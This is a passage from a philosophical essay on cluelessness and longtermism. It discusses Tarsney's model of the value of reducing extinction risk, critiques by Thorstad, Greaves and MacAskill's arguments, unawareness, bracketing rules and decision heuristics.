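| v_s | Value added per settled star per year | 30,000 valons (300 million people) |
| n(x) | Number of stars within x light years of Earth | 2.2 × 10^-5 per cubic light year out to 130,000 light years, then 2.9 × 10^-10 |
| s | Speed of settlement | A tenth of the speed of light |
| t_l | Time at which settlement begins | 0 (a thousand years from now) |
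| t_f | Time at which the last stars burn out | 10^14 years |
| r | Nullifying events per year | Left open |

This model can also be checked by hand when *r* is between about 10^-3 and 10^-5, because nearly all the value then comes from inside the Milky Way. Settlers have reached about 9.2 × 10^-8 × *t*³ stars by time *t*, and the integral of *t*³e^(−*rt*) is 6/*r*⁴. Multiplying by *v_s* and *p* gives

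EV(L) ≈ 3.3 × 10^-16 / r⁴,

which exceeds 1 when *r* is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. This is more than ten thousand times as lenient as the original threshold for an Earthbound civilisation. The fourth power also makes *r* the most important number in the model, since a tenfold fall in it makes the project ten thousand times as valuable.

At *r* = 10^-5 the project is worth about 33,000 valons, 99% of them within roughly the first million years. Tarsney therefore suspects that we should be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions. Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we can't be justified in believing that anything we do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. Even if he is right, the project could still be worth 33,000 valons, because almost all of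 that value comes much earlier.

### Will the risk fall?

Tarsney doesn't estimate *r*. He is fairly confident that it is below 0.01, but sees no clear reason to rule out 10^-20. The chance that another civilisation would replace us depends partly on how often intelligent civilisations arise in the universe, and estimates of that span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that *r* is small. He argues against combining two popular beliefs, that the risk of extinction is now very high, perhaps 20% a century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In his simplest model, every century is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* (here per century). Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds *fr* to the chance of surviving it. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, including this century and all later ones, so the cut is worth *fr*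 × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Even eliminating this century's risk would therefore be worth just one century of human life, however high the risk was, because later centuries would remain as dangerous as before.

In Tarsney's terms, 20% a century is an *r* of about 0.0022 a year. If that rate continued into the far future, the $1 million project would be worth about 0.00002 valons even with space settlement. That is a fifth of a QALY, compared with 10,000 QALYs for public health.

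Someone who thinks the present risk is high therefore needs it to fall steeply and soon. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries at today's value. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. He examines three arguments for expecting such a fall and finds none of them conclusive:

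- Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how this would reduce the risk by enough. A united world would care about everyone's survival, but some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so unity would make survival at most twenty times as important to them.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from a model of economic growth that richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas people who think the risk is high mostly blame new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards the Earth.
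- Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord, however, puts all natural risks together at one in ten thousand this century, out of a total risk of one in six.

These objections do more damage to hopes for the next few centuries than to Tarsney's model, in which *r* applies only after a thousand years. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper points out that a constant *r* from then on is compatible with a dangerous period that ends earlier. Thorstad also grants that our very distant descendants might be safer once they live many light years apart, and objects mainly that this would come too late. He doubts, however, that settlement would happen as the cubic model describes, because demographers expect the population to shrink and few civilisations would be so intent on expansion that they set out in every direction at once. These objections show that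 a low *r* needs an argument and that the existing arguments are weak, but not that a low *r* is very improbable, and Tarsney's case needs only a small probability.

### Why uncertainty favours the longtermist

Suppose you think *r* is equally likely to be 10^-3 or 10^-5 and that humanity will settle the stars. The project is worth almost nothing at 10^-3 and 33,000 valons at 10^-5, so its expected value is over 16,000 valons. Calculating its value at the average rate, about 5 × 10^-4, would wrongly give only 0.005 valons, because the expected value is an average of the project's values, not its value at the average rate. Even if you thought the lower rate quite unlikely, it would still account for almost all of the expected value.

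Tarsney uses this effect without specifying a full probability distribution, which would require too much guesswork. Instead, he uses the lowest probabilities one could reasonably assign to a few favourable possibilities. He suggests at least one in a thousand for space settlement and, given settlement, at least one in a thousand for an *r* of 10^-6 or less, which makes their joint probability at least one in a million. With settlement and an *r* of 10^-6, the project is worth 47 million valons, so its expected value is at least 47 valons.

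He also considers a future in which our descendants surround stars with Dyson spheres, structures that capture most of a star's energy, and use it to run simulated minds. An average star might then support 10^25 happy lives. If the probability of this scenario given settlement is at least one in a million, the expected value rises to about 160 billion valons. One of the paper's referees was willing to put the probability as low as 10^-1000, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

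The calculation leaves out futures that are as bad as these are good. Tarsney assumes in a footnote that, leaving aside the Dyson sphere scenario, a settled star has an expected value of at least zero. Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, who criticised an earlier draft in 2022, reply that our descendants might spread factory farming through space or simulate minds that suffer. A one-in-a-million probability of suffering on the scale of the Dyson sphere scenario would cancel that scenario's contribution. The critics don't think this overturns the paper's result, since good futures probably outweigh bad ones. But that is a substantive judgment about the far future, and Tarsney's method was supposed to require very few such judgments.

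### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

In the 47-valon calculation, the chance that the money saves humanity and that a long-lived, star-settling civilisation follows is *p* times one in a million, or 2 × 10^-20. Many people doubt that we should base decisions on such small probabilities. Philosophers call willingness to do so fanaticism, and often discuss it through "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises you an astronomical reward for the contents of your wallet, and maximising expected value seems to require handing them over.

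As a rough test, Tarsney proposes removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some probability, and seeing how much has to be removed before the ranking changes. On pessimistic assumptions, removing outcomes with a probability of about 10^-18 might be enough to make public health rank higher. If *p* is around 10^-7 and the favourable assumptions are each more likely than not, you might have to remove 10^-8 or more. In other work he has developed a theory of when an agent may ignore small probabilities, and by its standards he considers this choice borderline.

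The probability *p* is tiny partly because $1 million is a tiny share of what humanity could spend. That part of its smallness is less worrying than it looks, because a large enough group of donors could together have a substantial chance of making a difference. But pooling their money would not make Dyson spheres or an extremely stable civilisation any more likely, so the worry about fanaticism applies mainly to those assumptions. Friedman and colleagues add that the mugger can always promise more happy lives than any number of Dyson spheres could hold. Anyone who accepts Tarsney's calculation because its payoffs are so large needs some other reason to refuse the mugger.

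### The sign of *p*

Everything so far is multiplied by *p*, which has to account for whatever happens in the first thousand years. Friedman and colleagues object that the model assumes the project's effect lasts that long and only allows for it to fade afterwards. This isn't quite right, because *p* is the change in the probability of surviving the whole period, so an effect that fades after twenty years should already have made *p* smaller. But because *p* covers those thousand years, most of a sceptic's doubts concern it, and Tarsney's argument about *p* takes only a paragraph or two.

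That argument treats *p* as positive. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* acknowledges in a footnote that *p* could be negative, but adds that nobody would consider the project without judging *p* to be positive. In complex cluelessness, however, the agent cannot make that judgement. Research on pandemics could lead to better vaccines, but it could also publicise dangerous methods or cause a laboratory leak. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that serious attempts to shape the far future are, for systematic reasons, hard to predict and prone to backfire. A particular grant made today may not improve humanity's chances, even if humanity could improve them by working on survival for a thousand years, partly because it would discover its mistakes along the way.

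A further difficulty is that Tarsney defines *p* as the chance of survival if the money goes to pandemic research *minus* the chance if it goes to public health, but his estimate considers only the research. On Mogensen's view, public health spending also affects the risk of extinction, in an unknown direction. In the invented example from the previous section, saving one child lowered that risk by 10^-15 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise raised it by the same amount. Saving 333 lives would then change the expected chance of survival by anything from −1.3 × 10^-13 to +1.3 × 10^-13, and at either extreme the change is several times the size of Tarsney's estimate of *p*. So *p* could be positive or negative even if pandemic research were certain to help.

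Suppose the evidence only narrows *p* to between −10^-14 and 2 × 10^-14. EV(L) is proportional to *p*, so the cubic growth model gives the following values in valons, compared with 1 for public health.

| r per year | EV(L) at the lowest p | EV(L) at the highest p | Permissible under the maximality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | −0.0002 | 0.0003 | Public health only |
| 10^-4 | −1.7 | 3.3 | Either |
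| 10^-5 | −17,000 | 33,000 | Either |
| 10^-6 | −24 million | 47 million | Either |

No value of *r* makes the longtermist project better on every function, because at the bottom of the range the project always does harm. A more stable future increases the possible loss as much as the possible gain. With this interval, a rate below 0.000135 therefore makes the project permissible but not better, whereas it would make the project the better choice if *p* were known to be 2 × 10^-14.

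The same problem arises with the value of survival. In his closing section, Tarsney considers whether civilisations might drift between good and bad states, so that preserving one has an expected value close to zero. He thinks this would require an improbable coincidence, since the good and bad possibilities would have to balance almost exactly. This is a good reply for an agent with precise probabilities. But if the agent's credences are imprecise, survival can have a large positive expected value on some probability functions and a large negative one on others without any such coincidence.

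A donor who could show that *p* is positive would hardly need to know its size. At *r* = 10^-5 with space settlement, a *p* of 6 × 10^-19 would be enough to match public health. That is less than 1/30,000 of the figure Tarsney considers very conservative.

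## How should someone act if long-run effects cannot be weighed?

In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) tentatively recommends that a clueless donor look for projects with a more clearly positive expected effect on the far future, even if that means passing over bednets. She still felt "thoroughly clueless" about whether the long-run effects of bednets are good or bad. In 2016 she had tried to explain why donors feel uneasy, without recommending anything.

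### Greaves's later position

The talk considers several responses, one of which is to count more effects. By 2020, GiveWell's analysis of the Against Malaria Foundation also covered non-fatal illness, stillbirths, savings on treatment, lost immunity and mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. Greaves welcomes this, but the analysis still covers almost no effects on later generations.

Donors could instead guess at all the effects of their giving, however distant. Greaves is deeply uncomfortable with this. She might give a fifth of her salary to increase the future population, knowing that she could just as easily have guessed that an increase would be bad. A donor who guessed the opposite would be working against her, and the two would have done better to agree on a third project.

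Greaves also hopes that giving up on effective altruism is the wrong response, and she rejects ignoring the effects we cannot estimate. Her preferred option is to "go longtermist". She thinks cluelessness may support longtermism, although it is usually treated as an objection to it. If most of the value of any donation lies in the far future, donors should choose projects for their far-future effects, such as preventing human extinction or improving long-lasting political institutions.

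This helps only if we are less clueless about those projects than about bednets. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021, later a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025), Greaves and MacAskill argue that we are. One of their main examples is AI safety research. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Even on their lowest estimate of the future population, 10^14 people, the spending would save 100 lives per $100 in expectation.

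Greaves and MacAskill concede that little evidence guides these numbers, but deny that this makes every alternative reasonable. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were only 0.001%, and $1 billion reduced it by 0.001% of its size. The money would then save 10^14 × 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10,000 lives, or 0.001 lives per $100, which is fewer than bednets would save. They consider that combination of figures unreasonable. They take no position on whether credences may be imprecise, but doubt that any reasonable representor contains a function this pessimistic. They are less sure of this than of their claim about precise credences.

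Like Tarsney's estimate, however, Greaves and MacAskill's pessimistic case assumes that the money does some good. If $1 billion instead raised a 0.1% risk of catastrophe by a relative 0.01%, the expected loss would be 10 million lives, or one per $100. If even one probability function in the donor's representor gives this result, the maximality rule permits buying bednets instead. Greaves and MacAskill say only that it would be too pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than harm. But a donor with imprecise credences need only decline to say which is more likely.

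Some people dislike unknown odds and may prefer bednets for that reason. Greaves and MacAskill think this attitude, called ambiguity aversion, is irrational, and that it wouldn't clearly favour bednets anyway. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you will win $100 if the ball drawn is red. You may add a $100 bet that the same ball is black, or that a ball from a second urn, known to be half black, is black. The bet on the first urn has more ambiguous odds, but combined with the bet you already have, it guarantees you $100. An altruist should likewise care about ambiguity in how the world goes overall. It is already very unclear how likely humanity is to survive, and preparing for pandemics needn't make that less clear.

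### Unawareness and the catch-all

Unawareness means failing to conceive of some possible outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have missed the value of speeding up the scientific revolution and might have spread Christianity by force instead. Present-day longtermists may be missing something just as important.

Greaves and MacAskill don't think that being unaware of some possibilities or options calls for a new decision theory. They say that failing to distinguish possibilities finely enough is like lacking any other information, and doesn't make a choice irrational at the time. Possibilities nobody has thought of can go into a single "catchall" state. If the best options are ones nobody has considered, we can still assess the options we know about.

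The catch-all needs both a probability and a value, however. Let *c* be its probability, *K* an act's advantage over the alternative in the possibilities we have considered, and *U* its advantage in the others. The overall advantage is

(1 − c) × K + c × U.

If *K* is 1 and *c* is 0.2, the act is better as long as *U* is above −4. If *c* is 0.5, *U* must be above −1. Greaves and MacAskill offer no way to estimate either number, though they maintain that their figures remain reasonable once we allow for unawareness.

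Setting *U* to zero assumes that the unknown effects balance exactly, so it is not a neutral choice. There are reasons to expect these effects to be bad. In her talk, Greaves mentions PlayPumps, roundabouts that pumped water as children played on them but turned out worse than the hand pumps they replaced. There are also reasons to expect the effects to be good, since science has brought benefits that no medieval donor could have foreseen. These considerations are not exact counterparts, so the unknown effects produce complex rather than simple cluelessness.

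DiGiovanni's case against long-run comparisons centres on the claim that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to compare acts, so even informal best guesses should be severely indeterminate. The Effective Altruism Forum's *CFP*, a 2026 call for critiques of his argument, summarises it this way. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, cites the philosopher Joe Roussos for a similar argument that unawareness of some possibilities should lead to very imprecise credences. It also cites philosophers of science who see no principled way to assign a probability to a catch-all hypothesis covering theories nobody has yet invented.

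Greaves and MacAskill are right that nobody can act on a consideration they have never thought of. But a donor who knows such considerations exist must still decide how much to trust a calculation that omits them.

### Preserving options and avoiding extinction

A donor who doubts every current project could fund research into better ones, or save the money until someone finds one. Greaves and MacAskill think these options greatly strengthen their case for longtermism. To refute longtermism by arguing that the far future is too hard to influence, a critic would have to show that no present option has more than a negligible effect on the far future's expected value, and that almost certainly no later option will either.

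Research and savings help only if later people exist and use them well. A donor who is clueless about whether humanity's survival makes the future better therefore has the same doubt about giving our descendants more knowledge and money. Greaves and MacAskill point out that someone who expects the future to be bad can still try to improve it, for example by helping to give powerful AI systems better goals. But such work probably also changes the chance of extinction, so doubts about the value of survival affect it too. This objection is weaker against donors who have good grounds for thinking survival is valuable, and unawareness alone doesn't show that no donor has such grounds.

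Even those donors need a project that makes survival more likely. Friederich's objection applies to more than research on pathogens. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and publicising catastrophic risks could give ideas to people who want to cause harm. Kollin and colleagues use these examples to argue against the hope that extinction, or some other permanent outcome, makes the long run easier to assess. We may know that an outcome would be terrible without knowing which of our acts would make it less likely.

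These examples show how projects could backfire, but they don't show that backfiring is as likely as success. They are stronger objections to creating dangerous pathogens than to, say, stockpiling protective masks. Whether the remaining doubt makes a donor clueless depends on the project, so Friederich's general point about complicated causes cannot settle the question for every project.

### Bracketing

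Kollin and colleagues develop the response that Greaves rejected, which is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. This approach, which they call bracketing, does not treat distant people as less important. In an example from Greaves's talk, pressing a button would certainly cause a nuclear explosion in two thousand years. Bracketing forbids pressing it because we are not clueless about that effect.

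The rule concerns beneficiaries, which may be people, short periods of their lives, or regions of space and time. One act is at least as good as another for a group of beneficiaries if it gives the group at least as much expected total welfare on every probability function in the agent's representor. If neither act is at least as good as the other for a group, the agent is clueless about that group.

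"Bottom-up" bracketing sets aside each individual beneficiary about whom the agent is clueless, then picks the act that is better for the others taken together. "Top-down" bracketing, which Kollin and colleagues prefer, works as follows:

1. Find every group about which the agent is not clueless.
2. Discard any group that is contained in a larger one on the list.
3. Rank one act above another if it is at least as good for every remaining group and better for at least one.

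If the remaining groups favour different acts, the rule gives no ranking.

In their version of Mogensen's case, nets are worth 10 to one child and a wish is worth 1 to another. Future people get −100 if resources run out and 50 otherwise. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish and between 0.2 and 0.8 if the donor buys nets.

| Beneficiary | Nets | Wish | Advantage of nets |
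|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Child who wants a wish | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Future people | −70 to 20 | 5 | −75 to 15 |
| Everyone | −60 to 30 | 6 | −66 to 24 |

The donor is clueless about the total, so the maximality rule permits either gift. Both kinds of bracketing set aside future people and favour the nets, 10 to 1. (Kollin and colleagues actually start the range at 0.3. That is a slip, because the nets would then never be better for future people than the wish, the donor would not be clueless about them, and neither kind of bracketing would favour the nets. Starting at 0.2 gives the result they intend.)

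They prefer the top-down rule because of cases like this one. Act A gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Bob or Cara, depending on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Act B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the other two would get nothing from A. Whatever happens, B produces a total of 20 and A a total of 11. But the agent is clueless about the effects on Bob and on Cara separately, so bottom-up bracketing counts only Ann and chooses A. Top-down bracketing chooses B, because the agent is not clueless about the effects on all three together.

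*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, defends choosing A. Ann could complain if we chose B, but given what we know, neither Bob nor Cara could complain about A. The essay supports this with an infinite line of people, one at each whole-number level of welfare. If everyone gains 100, everyone is better off even though the pattern of welfare levels stays the same, so we should look at individuals before adding up their welfare. That seems right about the infinite case, but in any finite group a gain for everyone also raises the total, so it counts as better under both kinds of bracketing. The example therefore gives little reason to accept a certain loss of 9 to give Ann 1. The essay shared second prize in the competition that Thornley won, but according to Aldred and Tremlett, the judges did not significantly change their minds.

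Both rules can also rank options in a circle. Suppose option X gives two people 2 and 0, option Z gives them 0 and 5, and option Y gives the first person 1 and the second an expected value anywhere from −10 to 20. Bracketing ranks X above Y and Y above Z, since only the first person counts in those comparisons. But it ranks Z above X, because Z's total is certain to be higher. Someone who paid a little for each trade to a higher-ranked option could end up with their original option and less money.

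Kollin and colleagues reply that the agent should compare whole plans. The agent first discards any plan that involves a choice worse in total on every function, then uses bracketing only to compare the rest. This prevents the loss, but sometimes requires the agent to act against bracketing's own ranking of two outcomes. They also suspect that it is a poor guide to when to gather more information.

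### How the division of effects changes the verdict

DiGiovanni has raised a more basic problem, in a passage that *Impartial Partially* quotes. A donor can be confident that nets save lives and clueless about all their long-term effects. If we describe the effects this way, bracketing favours the nets. But the same donor could be confident that nets make one particular wonderful future less likely, because they might raise the risk of extinction, and clueless about everything else. Under that description, bracketing counts against the nets.

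The table can show this if we divide future people into those of the next two centuries and everyone later. Suppose the nets' advantage is between −40 and −20 for the earlier group, because of environmental damage, and between −35 and 35 for the later one. If the worst cases for both groups occur together, and so do the best, the combined range is still −75 to 15, but the donor is now clueless only about the later group. Adding the other three beneficiaries to the earlier group gives the nets an advantage of between −31 and −11, so both kinds of bracketing now favour the *wish*.

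*Impartial Partially* answers that people are the natural units because their welfare is what matters, which would rule out divisions of the future chosen for convenience. But as Greaves's story of the old lady shows, even small acts change who is born, and it is unclear how to compare two acts for someone who will exist only if we choose one of them. Kollin and colleagues suggest matching people who play similar roles in the two futures, or using regions of space and time instead. They add that counting non-existence as zero might make bracketing give less guidance, since different acts could then be better for different possible people. A donor needs a justified way to divide up the far future before bracketing can recommend bednets, and there is no agreement yet on how to do this.

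### Bracketing moral views

In October 2025, DiGiovanni proposed metanormative bracketing, which applies the top-down rule to normative views instead of effects. Each view combines a moral theory with standards for forming beliefs and making decisions. The agent finds the largest sets of views that can together rank two acts. If those sets agree on the ranking, the agent follows it.

Kicking a puppy could have good or bad effects on the far future, so an impartial consequentialist with imprecise credences may be unable to say that it is wrong. Metanormative bracketing addresses this worry. Suppose you give 60% weight to the consequentialist view, on which the value of kicking the puppy ranges from −1,000 to 1,000, and 40% to a view that forbids cruelty and scores the kick at −1. The weighted average runs from −600.4 to 599.6, so the consequentialist view prevents any verdict. Metanormative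 bracketing sets that view aside, leaving the view that forbids the kick.

The rule's implications for donors are less clear. A longtermist view with precise credences ranks bednets against preventing extinction, so the rule does not set it aside, and on that view the stakes are enormous. If all views measure stakes on one scale, even a little weight on this one could determine the choice. DiGiovanni denies that we can simply transfer its expected values to such a scale, because he thinks the reasons behind them are weak. He therefore leans towards near-term causes, but someone who trusts long-run estimates more could use the same rule and remain a longtermist.

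The problem of division returns in a milder form. Someone who values both honesty and loyalty may hold one view or two, and the answer can affect the sets of views to which the rule applies. *Impartial Partially* also objects that DiGiovanni justifies ignoring a silent view on the basis that it gives no grounds for complaint about either act, yet his rule can keep such a view if it yields a ranking when combined with others. Ignoring each silent view separately would remove this real tension, but the rule would then face the same kind of objection as bottom-up bracketing, since two views that are each silent may together favour one act.

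### Heuristics

In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), Thorstad and Mogensen distinguish the rationality of an act from the rationality of the procedure used to choose it. They argue that ordinary people can't reasonably be expected to calculate every long-run effect, and can rationally use simple rules that reduce or ignore information about the distant future. For instance, a donor might follow a charity evaluator's ranking without claiming to know that the top charity has the best overall consequences.

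Thorstad and Mogensen's appeal to heuristics requires less change to moral theory than bracketing does. Kollin and colleagues revise the account of which act to choose, whereas a heuristic can be a sensible way to choose even if the usual account is correct. Thorstad and Mogensen also criticise models of cluelessness that use imprecise credences, partly because the accompanying decision rules permit too much. Kollin and colleagues reply that a rule's inconvenient verdicts are no evidence about what we should believe.

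Heuristics suit Greaves's everyday examples, such as taking a job or giving up caffeine, where people need a workable way to decide and can often learn from the results. They help less when a donor wants to know which charity most improves the whole future. We can test whether a simple rule saves lives over ten years, but no one has been able to compare such rules by their effects over ten thousand years.
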